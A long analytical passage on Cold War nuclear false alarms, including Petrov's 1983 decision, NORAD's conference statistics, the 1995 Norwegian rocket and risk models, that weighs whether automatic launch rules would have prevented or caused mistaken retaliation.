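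Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm is also the easiest to program. According to Forden and colleagues, he decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. A machine that required at least six missiles would not have launched, but only by luck, because the number of missiles reported probably depended on how many clouds happened to catch the light. A minimum in the hundreds would have protected much better against false alarms. Petrov's training had taught him to expect an attack of that size, according to Korducki.

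Such a high minimum would have been a fairly small drawback for a machine connected to Oko. The satellites watched American ICBM fields, and a first strike from those fields would almost certainly have been large. A small, fast attack on command posts would more likely have come from submarines or from missiles in Europe, which the satellites did not watch.

Under the detonation rule, the machine would not have launched without an explosion, however many missiles the computer reported. The lack of an explosion also settled Petrov's own doubts, once enough time had passed for the first warheads to arrive.

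### Training data, calibration data and a mistaken order

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. According to Podvig, who takes the story from a 2003 history by Mikhail Pervov, the unit's commander wanted to demonstrate the system, so he ran the combat computer in training mode without telling the division or the army above him. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the resulting alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the first supposed impact.

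The incident resembles NORAD's false attack of November 1979, which came almost two years later. Under the message rule, a machine at the General Staff would have launched, presumably at China. A delay would have prevented this only if it had lasted until the last seven minutes. A machine that took its radar reports from the site's computer would also have launched, even though the radar had detected nothing.

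The two-sensor rule should have prevented a launch, because no satellite reported an attack. But Oko was not yet in regular service and was designed to watch American missile fields, so it could neither confirm nor rule out an attack from China. Designers would have had to choose between a system that could never respond to a Chinese attack and one that accepted radar data alone for attacks from that direction. The second system would have launched on the false alarm.

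The 1978 alarm gives some support to Podvig's reading of 1983. It reached the General Staff, officers above the radar site rejected it, and nobody started the retaliatory procedure. The comparison is imperfect because the commander at the radar site knew he was running a demonstration and could have explained the alarm to anyone who asked, while nobody at Serpukhov-15 could explain the 1983 alarm.

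Much less is known about a similar error in March 1979, when the warning system processed as real the trajectory of an American missile used for calibration. Podvig groups this error with the 1978 case, which suggests that the trajectory came from stored data. If so, a machine following the message rule would probably have launched, and so would one relying on radar reports, unless it required more than one missile. If the missile was actually in flight, satellites might have detected it too, and the two-sensor rule would have given less protection.

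In the mid-1970s, a malfunction in the command system, not the warning system, automatically generated an order for the Strategic Rocket Forces to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, reports that the order apparently went to about thirty command centres, from the central command post down to the divisions. One divisional centre obeyed, but the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

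No sensor had reported an attack and no contact had failed, so none of the five rules would have produced a launch. But even with the strictest launch condition, a fault in the equipment that transmits orders might generate an order that the machine never issued. In this case, officers at nearly thirty command centres kept a false order from taking effect. If missiles had responded to transmitted orders without their crews, as Perimeter later made possible, fewer people would have been able to stop one. The order in the 1970s was only to raise the alert level, though, and a launch order would have had to pass further safeguards.

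Soviet planners could also have drawn the opposite lesson. Officers who ignored one order because they thought it was a mistake might have ignored a genuine order for the same reason. This would have been an argument for automation to a government that wanted to guarantee retaliation.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site and climbed to about 1,500 km, within view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. According to Chatham House, it resembled a submarine-launched American Trident missile on radar. Norway had sent notice of the launch to neighbouring countries on 21 December, but the radar's operators probably never received it. By all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

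Accounts disagree about how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal during the incident, and many later accounts repeat this. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin saw a demonstration of one the day after. Early press reports were also unreliable. A Russian news agency reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defences in the region. Even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, the standard procedure would have allowed him and the military leaders to send only the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did.

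A machine relying on radar would probably have launched if it treated a single missile as an attack and did not wait to predict where it would land. The rocket was flying towards the North Pole, so tracking it for longer would have shown that it was not going to land in Russia. A machine that waited for several missiles or for an explosion would not have launched.

The two-sensor rule would also have prevented a launch, but partly by chance. Chatham House notes that two Russian satellites were working correctly that day and covering the American missile fields. They were not watching Norway. Because the rocket was real, a satellite with a view of northern Norway could have confirmed the radar detection. Better satellite coverage would therefore have made a two-sensor system more likely to classify the rocket as an attack, unless someone had entered Norway's notice into its data beforehand.

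## How often did the warning systems err, and how much was an alarm worth as evidence?

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held about 98 conferences a year on possible missile threats, and none of the threats was an attack. Even if a real attack had come once a century, only about one in 10,000 of these warnings would have been real. For the rarer warnings that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the figure would have been about one in 230, so a machine that launched on either kind of warning would almost always have launched on a false alarm.

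### What NORAD counted

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's own figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
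| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater published the same figures for 1979. For the first half of 1980, they reported 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. The routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Each began because a sensor had detected something physical, or because operators had changed a sensor's position or settings in a way that might produce odd data. Marsh adds that NORAD recorded every launch it detected, including test flights it already expected from intelligence. Some routine conferences therefore followed correct reports of harmless events.

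A much-quoted total of false missile warnings appears to be a count of routine conferences, most of which were called for reasons other than a suspected attack. According to *Let's go No-LOW*, an article opposing launch on warning, the Center for Defense Information counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, of which more than 5 per cent needed a second look. NORAD held 17,796 routine conferences from 1977 to 1983. Subtracting these from the total leaves 2,988 for 1984, which is close to the routine figures for the preceding years.

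The conferences on possible threats are a better measure of false alarms, but they were not near-launches either, since they were the lowest of the three levels. The seven years saw 999 of them, compared with six Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conference.

Sources disagree slightly about the number of Threat Assessment Conferences. Hart and Goldwater's report of October 1980 lists four since the start of 1979. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* does the same. Four is more likely to be right, because NORAD's table shows only two in 1980 and the White House account of the 6 June alarm describes only a Missile Display Conference.

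The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh gives three reasons: more sensitive sensors had entered service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The increase therefore does not show that the equipment was getting worse.

The absence of Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980 is weak evidence that the warning systems improved. Marsh states that there were no false alarms after that year, but she counts a false alarm only if it led to a Threat Assessment Conference. By the time she wrote, NORAD's commander would probably have stopped the process earlier if the sensor site did not confirm the warning. The same fault might therefore have led to a conference in 1980 but not in 1984. GAO found that false events continued after the repairs that followed the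 1980 alarms.

### The chance that an alarm is real

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often attacks happen as well as how well the sensors work. If attacks are extremely rare, even a good warning system will produce more false alarms than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Suppose that real attacks come at an average rate of *a* per year, that the system detects each one with probability *d*, and that false alarms come at a rate of *f* per year. Over a long period the system will give *ad* true alarms and *f* false ones each year. The chance that any one alarm is real is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

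P(real) = ad / (ad + f)

The table assumes one attack per century (*a* = 0.01) and a system that detects nearly every attack (*d* ≈ 1).

| Type of alarm | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on a possible threat, January 1979 to June 1980 | 98 | 0.01% |
| Threat Assessment Conference, January 1979 to early October 1980 | 2.3 | 0.4% |
| Threat Assessment Conference, 1977 to 1983 | 0.86 | 1.2% |
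| Rate needed for 90% confidence | 0.0011 | 90% |

If one real attack came each century, there would be 230 false Threat Assessment Conferences for every real one at the 1979–80 rate. To be 90 per cent sure that an alarm was real, a government would need nine true alarms for every false one, so false alarms would have to come less than once in about 900 years.

The rate of one attack a century is a guess, because neither country ever suffered a nuclear attack, but the result does not depend heavily on it. Even at a rate of one attack every ten years, the chance that a Threat Assessment Conference concerned a real attack would be only about 4 per cent.

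No government could have shown from experience that its system met the 900-year standard. If false alarms came once in ten years on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in thirty years. A clean record over most of the Cold War would have ruled out only rates much higher than the one required. The rate also changes as equipment ages, and false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. Designers would have had to rely on calculation instead. According to the same report, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic space shuttle accident at about 1 in 100,000, but two of 135 flights ended in fatal accidents.

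The formula treats all alarms of one type as equally strong evidence, but their strength varied. A warning of hundreds of missiles, detected by both satellites and radars, would have been much stronger evidence than a single track on one radar. The relevant *f* for an automatic launch system is the rate at which false data would meet its launch condition, which differs between launch rules.

The false-alarm rate for the message rule can be estimated only roughly. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980. If every such fault had looked like an attack, a message reporting an attack would have had a 0.3 to 0.5 per cent chance of being true. Some of the faults were presumably less alarming, so the real figure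 may have been higher. The rate for the detonation rule can't be estimated, because none of the documented false alarms met both of its conditions. Their absence is consistent with a very low rate but does not show that the rate was low enough.

### When an attack seems likely

An alarm is worth more during a crisis, because an attack is then more likely. In the *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) compare intelligence about an enemy's intentions to a Bayesian prior, which is an estimate, made before the sensor data arrive, of how likely an attack is. They note that American forces spent 30 days on raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis.

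Suppose the chance of an attack during a 30-day crisis was one in ten. At a rate of 2.3 false Threat Assessment Conferences a year, officers could expect about 0.19 in those 30 days. An alarm would then have about a 35 per cent chance of being real, which is far higher than in peacetime, but it would still more likely be false. If hastily deployed radars and untrained crews tripled the number of false alarms, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 15 per cent.

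NORAD's procedure apparently gave international tension more weight than this. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already have supplied one sign, so a single faulty sensor could have supplied the second. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to treat such a failure as a positive sign of attack.

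A machine built on this formula would have followed the two-sensor rule in quiet times and something close to the single-sensor rule in a crisis, with elements of the loss-of-contact rule. Requiring less evidence makes some sense when an attack is more likely, but tension between governments does not make a radar less likely to register a satellite as a missile. The formula would have removed the cross-check against such errors for as long as the crisis lasted.

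### Missed attacks and false alarms

A government could reduce false alarms by making its warning system less sensitive, but it would then be more likely to miss a real attack. Marsh points out that a policy that lowers the probability of failing to retaliate when an attack is coming raises the probability of retaliating when none is, and vice versa.

Raising the brightness threshold on an infrared satellite reduces false reports from fires and reflections, but may also cause it to miss some faint missiles. Hayes finds that current American doctrine accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces in overseas theatres.

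This means that *d* and *f* in the formula tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that a stricter setting cut false Threat Assessment Conferences by nine-tenths, to 0.23 a year, but also made the system miss half of all attacks. The chance that an alarm was real would rise from 0.4 to about 2 per cent, so the alarm would still probably be false.

The right threshold for acting on an alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. If there are 230 false alarms for every real one, launching on an alarm makes sense only if failing to launch in a real attack would be at least 230 times as bad as launching by mistake. That is hard to argue for a country that could survive the attack and retaliate with its remaining weapons. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it can be a sensible response even to an alarm that is almost certainly false. The American conferences let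 officers use the same warning for both purposes, with a low threshold for protecting aircraft and a much higher one for considering retaliation. An automatic launch system needs the higher threshold from the start, so it would miss more attacks.

More time can reduce both errors, but waiting leaves less time for an early launch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, staff at American warning centres have at most three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. In two past false alarms, staff reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts as a result.

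*Characterizing Human Performance*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, also reports that analysts who see many false alarms develop a bias towards finding no threat. The slides describe this mainly as a laboratory result, with few studies in working conditions. Given NORAD's numbers, an officer who assumed that an alarm was false would nearly always have been right, but might also have dismissed a real attack. A machine with a fixed threshold would not develop this bias, which is an argument for automation if the main fear is a missed attack.

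### Why the American system was unreliable

GAO found that NORAD's computers were poorly suited to their task. The Air Force had begun a programme called 427M to replace them in 1968. The new system was due to become operational in 1976, but in May 1981 GAO did not expect it to be operational until November. The system by then consisted of 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions.

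GAO blamed the delays on divided management and unsuitable equipment. In 1975 four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD, controlled the work of eight contractors. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had directed NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as they arrived. NORAD's programmers had to write complicated software to compensate. Because the computers lacked capacity, NORAD put off 49 requirements for missile warning and tracked most of the more than 4,000 objects in space with less accurate methods than it had planned. GAO did not link the poorer tracking to any particular false alarm, but it would have made a falling satellite or rocket body harder to recognise. The computers in Cheyenne Mountain also lacked an uninterruptible power supply.

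The Air Force nevertheless accepted the system in September 1979, according to a later GAO summary. About two months after that, the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. Hart and Goldwater had criticised the government's slow rules for buying computers, but GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the false alarms. It attributed the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 to errors in operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

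GAO considered those failures preventable and thought NORAD's new message checks and a separate $16 million test centre should stop them from recurring. It was less hopeful about mistaken sensor reports, such as the one from Mount Hebo, because no system could cover every exception. Faults inside NORAD caused two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, and objects that sensors detected or seemed to detect led to the other two. If NORAD had eliminated all its internal faults, the rate of conferences would have fallen from 2.3 to about 1.1 a year. The chance that such an alarm was real would have doubled, but only to about 0.9 per cent.

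GAO later found that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically, so their displays could have differed during a real attack. An automatic system that launched only when the displays matched might therefore have rejected a genuine warning.

### What the Soviet record permits

No source gives comparable yearly figures for Soviet alarms or calls to the leadership. Podvig is confident that the most serious incidents are known, but his confidence does not extend to the ordinary false alarms that officers dismissed at lower levels, and an estimate of *f* would have to include those.

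The Soviet early-warning system produced at least three false warnings between 1977 and 1991 (in 1978, 1979 and 1983), or one every five years. If the United States had attacked once a century and the system had detected every attack, a Soviet alarm would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance of being real. Podvig believes that alarms like the one in 1983 reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so the chance was probably much lower.

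The two countries' most serious alarms are also difficult to compare. Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 alarm as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference in which leaders decided not to retaliate. The second comparison depends on the disputed story that Yeltsin used his Cheget terminal during the incident. If he did not, neither country has a documented case of a false alarm leading its national leader to consider a launch.

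## What do risk models say about the chance of launching on a false alarm?

Estimates from risk models differ widely. In one model, a false alarm that could cause a launch occurs about once a year if a single type of sensor is enough, but less than once in 19,000 years if two types must agree. Another implies that if machines had replaced the national leaders on both sides, the chance of a mistaken launch would have been roughly 5 per cent a year. The estimates differ mainly because the models count different events as alarms and make different assumptions about whether sensors fail independently. Almost all the models include a human decision before launch, so applying them to an automatic system requires changing that step.

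### Two alarms at the same time

A machine following the two-sensor rule could launch by mistake if a false alarm from the satellites happened to overlap one from the radars. Suppose the satellites produce *r₁* false alarms a year, each lasting *t₁*, and the radars produce *r₂*, each lasting *t₂*, with both durations measured in years. A radar alarm will overlap a particular satellite alarm if it starts less than *t₂* before the satellite alarm begins, or at any time before the satellite alarm ends. This window has a length of *t₁ + t₂*, and on average *r₂(t₁ + t₂)* radar alarms will start within it. With *r₁* satellite alarms a year, the result is:

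overlaps per year ≈ r₁ × r₂ × (t₁ + t₂)

NORAD held conferences on possible threats at a rate of 98 a year in 1979 and early 1980. If each of the two types of sensor had caused 49 of them and every alarm had lasted ten minutes, the formula would give 49 × 49 × 20 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year. That is about 0.09 overlaps a year, or one every eleven years. If the alarms had to overlap for at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch, the interval would be about sixteen years.

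The formula works only if an alarm from one type of sensor makes an alarm from the other no more likely. This isn't true if a fault in a computer that processes both sets of data can set off both alarms. If one in every hundred satellite alarms came from a fault that also produced a false radar alarm, there would be a double alarm about every two years, five times as often as by chance. Even if only one in 540 had a shared cause, there would be twice as many double alarms in total as by chance alone.

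The simulated attack of November 1979 may have been such a case. One such event in the seven years from 1977 to 1983 would be a rate of 0.14 a year, which is higher than the rate of chance overlaps in the example. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, but it is enough to show that the formula's result is not an upper limit on the danger.

### Once a year or once in 19,000 years

Marsh made a similar calculation for two American launch policies. She defined launch on warning as the United States launching some of its ICBMs after one family of sensors reported an attack and the sensor site confirmed it. Launch under attack required reports from two families and a predicted impact on friendly territory. The President still made the decision, but the evidence required is close to what the single-sensor and two-sensor rules require.

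To estimate the risk of launch on warning, Marsh counted the six Threat Assessment Conferences as false alarms and divided them by six years to get a rate of one a year. Her table covers seven years, so the rate should be 0.86 a year, which makes little difference. She concluded that the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year if the President acted on such alarms.

For launch under attack, Marsh estimated how often two false alarms would occur close enough together for both to support a launch. She assumed that alarms arrived at random at a combined rate of one a year. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes about three minutes to carry out, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 out of the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of 19,467 years. For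 SLBMs, the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years. Marsh considered these waits minimums because two successive alarms might come from the same family of sensors. If the two families produced equal numbers of alarms, the ICBM figure would double to about 39,000 years.

The difference from the eleven years in the earlier example comes almost entirely from the number of alarms. Overlaps depend on one rate multiplied by another, so using about 100 times as many alarms produces thousands of times as many overlaps. Marsh reasonably used the smaller number because most conferences on possible threats never involved a display of missiles heading for North America, and two alarms would also have to show roughly the same launch and impact points. But officers did much of the sorting that reduced 98 alarms a year to one or two. A machine would have to do that sorting with programmed checks,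 and its false-alarm rate would depend on how well they worked.

The six alarms themselves present a more serious problem. Marsh states that in every case the sensor site had no indication of a launch. Hart and Goldwater contradict this for the Mount Hebo radar and the Soviet training launch, but it is true of the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms. Those errors arose after the data had left the sensors, so Marsh's calculation, which assumes separate sensor failures, hardly applies to them. These alarms also would not have met her own condition for launch on warning, because the site would have refused to confirm the attack. Her figure of one a year is therefore a better guide to the message rule than to the single-sensor rule.

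Her timings also imply that even a machine that decided instantly could miss the deadline if it waited for both families of sensors. The second family would report between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after a launch. If an SLBM took 12 minutes to arrive, the order would have to be given within nine minutes of its launch, so the slowest report would come half a minute too late.

Marsh also describes a model, published by Bernard Bereanu in the early 1980s, that assumes full automation. It joins the American and Soviet warning and launch systems in a single circuit, so one false alarm automatically leads both countries to launch. Marsh objects that separate computers handled warning and launching, and that people judged the data at every step. The objection is sound for the forces that existed, but it would not apply to an automatic launch system, whose designers would have connected warning and launching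 deliberately.

### Alarms that outlast the time for a decision

An alarm can be dangerous even if no other sensor supports it, because officers may run out of time to explain it. Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, and Brian Crissey built a simulation around this possibility in 1984. As Marsh describes it, their version of launch on warning treated any alarm as a threat, and therefore a reason to launch, unless officers could show it was harmless. Retaliation became automatic once the alarm lasted past the point where the missiles had to be used or lost.

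Both researchers then joined the political scientist Michael Wallace to study false alarms during a crisis. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data. The study found that a country would have almost no time for a decision unless it adopted launch on warning. Under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

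A later model, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, uses the same method for unresolved alarms. It assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms clear quickly and a few last much longer. If the average alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the share still unresolved at the deadline is:

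share unresolved = e^(−w/y)

The table illustrates the method for one country in a 30-day crisis. It assumes that alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the middle of the range that Barrett and colleagues adopt. It also assumes that alarms occur as often as conferences on possible threats did from 1977 to 1983, an average of 143 a year. At that rate, there would be about twelve alarms during the crisis.

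| Time for a decision | Alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 minutes (SLBM attack on the United States) | 40% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 49% |
| 20.25 minutes (ICBM attack on the United States) | 0.3% | 4% |

The figure of about 50 per cent is therefore plausible on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on the time available to resolve an alarm. An unresolved alarm within a month would be almost certain if most alarms appeared to show submarine missiles, but unlikely if all of them appeared to show ICBMs.

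The model's weakest assumption is that an unresolved alarm would be enough to cause a launch. Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey had counted ordinary conferences as false alarms, although NORAD resolved nearly all of them without involving senior officials. Counting only Threat Assessment Conferences, at their average rate for 1977 to 1983, gives about a 7 per cent chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis. Defenders of the model would probably reply that peacetime rates are a poor guide to a crisis. Blair's account of how NORAD treated failed sensors in a crisis and the false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis both support that reply.

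The shape of the distribution is also uncertain, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more data is needed to check it. Under an exponential distribution, an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. But an alarm might last because its cause is unusually confusing, which would make very long alarms more common than the model predicts. On the other hand, officers might work faster as the deadline approached.

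Sennott's 1988 chapter, *Overlapping False Alarms: Reason for Concern?*, continued this work. Barrett and colleagues used it and the 1986 study for their estimate of how long alarms last and for treating an unresolved alarm during a crisis as a sign of attack. Longer alarms are also more likely to overlap, because there is more time for another to begin. In the example with 49 alarms from each type of sensor, reducing the average duration from ten minutes to 3.5 would lengthen the interval between overlaps from eleven years to 31.

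Designers choose how a machine with a launch deadline treats unresolved alarms. If it launches unless someone proves the alarm false in time, the 50 per cent result is an estimate of the chance of a launch order in a long crisis. If it does nothing unless a second sensor confirms the attack, an unresolved alarm does not cause a launch, but the machine may fail to respond to a real attack.

### From a false alarm to a launch

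Barrett and colleagues estimated how often a crisis would occur and whether leaders would act on an alarm, which Wallace and colleagues had not done. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a mistaken launch requires that a serious false alarm occurs, officers refer it to the national leaders, and the leaders decide to launch. The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises. During a crisis, an unresolved alarm from a single sensor can also reach the leaders. A nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other country could also lead to a mistaken launch, but in the model this adds much less to the risk than ordinary false alarms do.

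The main inputs are as follows.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 or 2 a year, averaging 0.86 | NORAD figures for 1977–83 |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD figures for 1977–83 |
| Chance of a crisis beginning | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
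| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | 0 to 100%, averaging one-third | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging one-half | No known cases |

A computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculated the risk for each. The average chance of a mistaken launch by either country was about 2 per cent a year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Assuming that leaders would launch on an alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to about 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Crises therefore contributed about half of the average risk, although the two countries would be in crisis for only about 14 hours a year under the model's inputs.

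The model's 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, or from 0.001 to 5 per cent if launches can happen only in a crisis. The ranges and trends deserve more weight than any single result, according to the paper describing the model.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how likely leaders would be to launch on a false alarm. Because there are so few cases, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for each occasion on which leaders had held back. After *n* such occasions and no launches, this method gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). Counting the Norwegian rocket incident as the only refusal in a calm period gives one-third. Podvig doubts that Russian leaders considered a launch that day, and if the incident is excluded, the estimate rises to one-half. Ten genuine refusals would reduce it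 to one-twelfth. The estimate reflects the lack of cases more than how a President or General Secretary would have behaved.

Barrett and colleagues use the same method to estimate the chance that officers refer an alarm to the leaders. If Threat Assessment Conferences had been less frequent, officers would have declined to refer an alarm fewer times, so the model's estimate of the chance of referral would be higher. This partly cancels the benefit of having fewer false alarms. They defend the method by saying that they were looking for a credible range, not a best estimate, and that the model also leaves out many ways in which a war might begin.

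Other estimates do little to confirm the one by Barrett and colleagues. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, put the annual chance that nuclear deterrence would fail at around 1 per cent. That is close to their median, but his figure covers all causes of nuclear war, while theirs covers only false alarms. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, says existing estimates vary widely and are of questionable validity, because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He still thinks studying the question can help governments choose policies, even if it never produces a precise answer.

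### Replacing the leaders with a machine

Barrett and colleagues' inputs allow a rough calculation for an automatic system, although they did not model one. Their probability of launching in response to a false alarm averages one-third in calm periods and one-half in crises. For a machine that always launches when its condition is met, the probability is one. This triples the calm-period risk from about 1 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, and doubles the crisis risk from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The total is about 5 per cent a year, or an average of one mistaken launch every 20 years.

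This assumes that officers still decide which alarms reach the machine. If the machine takes over earlier, the system loses their judgement too.

| When both countries' machines launch | Approximate rate of mistaken launches |
|---|---|
| On any alarm that officers refer, but only during crises | 0.02 a year |
| On any alarm that officers refer, at any time | 0.05 a year |
| On every Threat Assessment Conference | 1.7 a year |
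| On every conference about a possible threat | 285 a year |

The last two rates come directly from the NORAD figures and assume that Soviet alarms were equally frequent. They are not forecasts, because a government that survived such a machine's first mistake would have switched it off or redesigned it. Most of the protection in the model comes from the officers who filter alarms before the leaders see them. Automating only the leaders' decision doubles or triples the estimated risk, while automating the officers' decisions as well raises it by a much larger factor.

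The earlier study gives some support to the estimate for crises. If the chance of a crisis beginning averages 2.7 per cent a year and half of all crises produce a severe enough alarm, a machine that acted on those alarms would have about a 1.3 per cent chance of launching each year. This support is limited because Barrett and colleagues borrowed much of their treatment of crises from Wallace and colleagues.

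Another result in the 2013 paper suggests a lower figure. The median rate at which false alarms reach the leaders is about 0.01 a year, barely above the median launch probability of 0.009. Taken literally, this would mean that the leaders prevented almost no launches and that replacing them with an automatic system would hardly change the risk. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs, in which leaders refuse to launch in half to two-thirds of cases. Rounding and the use of medians may explain some of the gap. A range of 1 to 5 per cent a year is therefore a safer estimate than the upper figure alone.

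Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, during which no mistaken launch occurred. That record rules out an annual risk above 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It is not enough to distinguish well between the human and automatic cases, because the chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch is 47 per cent at an annual risk of 2 per cent and still 15 per cent at an annual risk of 5 per cent. People also made the decisions during those years, so the record does not show what a machine would have done.

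The model also treats the Soviet warning system and launch procedure as equivalent to the American ones. Podvig's evidence that Soviet leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions before launching makes this doubtful. If a Soviet machine had followed the same rule, the Soviet share of the estimated risk would have been close to zero. The 5 per cent figure applies only to machines that launch before impact.

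In the model, more warning time greatly reduces the risk from human leaders, because officers can resolve more alarms before the deadline. If one country moved its missile submarines far enough away to give the other as much warning as an ICBM attack would, and the other believed it had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year. If both did so, it would fall to 0.3 per cent. A machine would gain the same benefit only if its designers made it wait instead of launching as soon as its condition was met.

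## Did human judgement stop the alarms, or would good rules have done as well?

People decided against launching in every documented false alarm, but in most cases they relied on a check that designers could have programmed into a machine. Suppose a machine had read satellites and radars directly and launched only if both indicated an attack. Once infrared satellites were in service, it would not have launched in any of these alarms, except possibly after the Soviet training launch of March 1980. The case for human judgement is strongest for the alarms of 1967 and 1983, when people used knowledge that no sensor supplied. People could also respond to failures that nobody had foreseen when writing the rules.

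### The case for people

Chatham House argues that good human judgement has prevented nuclear use in several near misses, often because individuals acted against protocol. Schwartz and Horowitz, in War on the Rocks in August 2026, discuss how automation can make a threat of retaliation more credible, but they accept that some Cold War false alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation if a person had not noticed the error.

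Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, goes further in *Salvific User Error*, an article in *Survival 68.2 (April-May 2026)*. He argues that people have saved the world from nuclear war by using common sense to depart from their instructions. According to the Russian news outlet RTVI, Orlando builds on the early nuclear strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. In his view, deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. Human doubt, fear and caution therefore help keep deterrence stable. A machine has none of these and copes badly with situations its standard procedures don't cover.

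Some of Orlando's historical evidence is doubtful. He writes that Petrov took no action in 1983 and that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the missiles. Podvig's reconstruction of that night contradicts both claims. Orlando also credits the Greenland radar station with explaining the moon alarm of 1960, but according to the Air Defense Command's history, NORAD's staff explained it.

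Other incidents support him better. In October 1979 the Pentagon duty officer chose not to call senior officials, although the written procedure technically required it. In the 1970s nearly thirty Soviet command centres ignored a mistaken alert order. Petrov overrode instructions that treated the computer's readout as decisive, and according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he was officially reprimanded for not following protocol. But none of these people had to decide whether to give or obey a launch order.

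Soviet officers had two reasons to doubt an alarm, neither of which was in the sensor data. Podvig writes that they expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional conflict, so an attack without that build-up seemed unlikely. They also knew that their warning equipment often failed, and they tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Their job included deciding whether to trust the information as well as processing it.

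However, the same expectation could make a false alarm more convincing. An officer who expects war to follow a crisis has less reason to doubt a warning that arrives during one. The political context that helped Petrov doubt the computer could have led someone else to believe it.

### The case for rules

The table lists seven alarms for which there are accounts of why people rejected the warning. For each alarm, the last column gives a rule that would have led a machine to reject the warning too.

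| Alarm | Why people rejected it | A rule with the same result |
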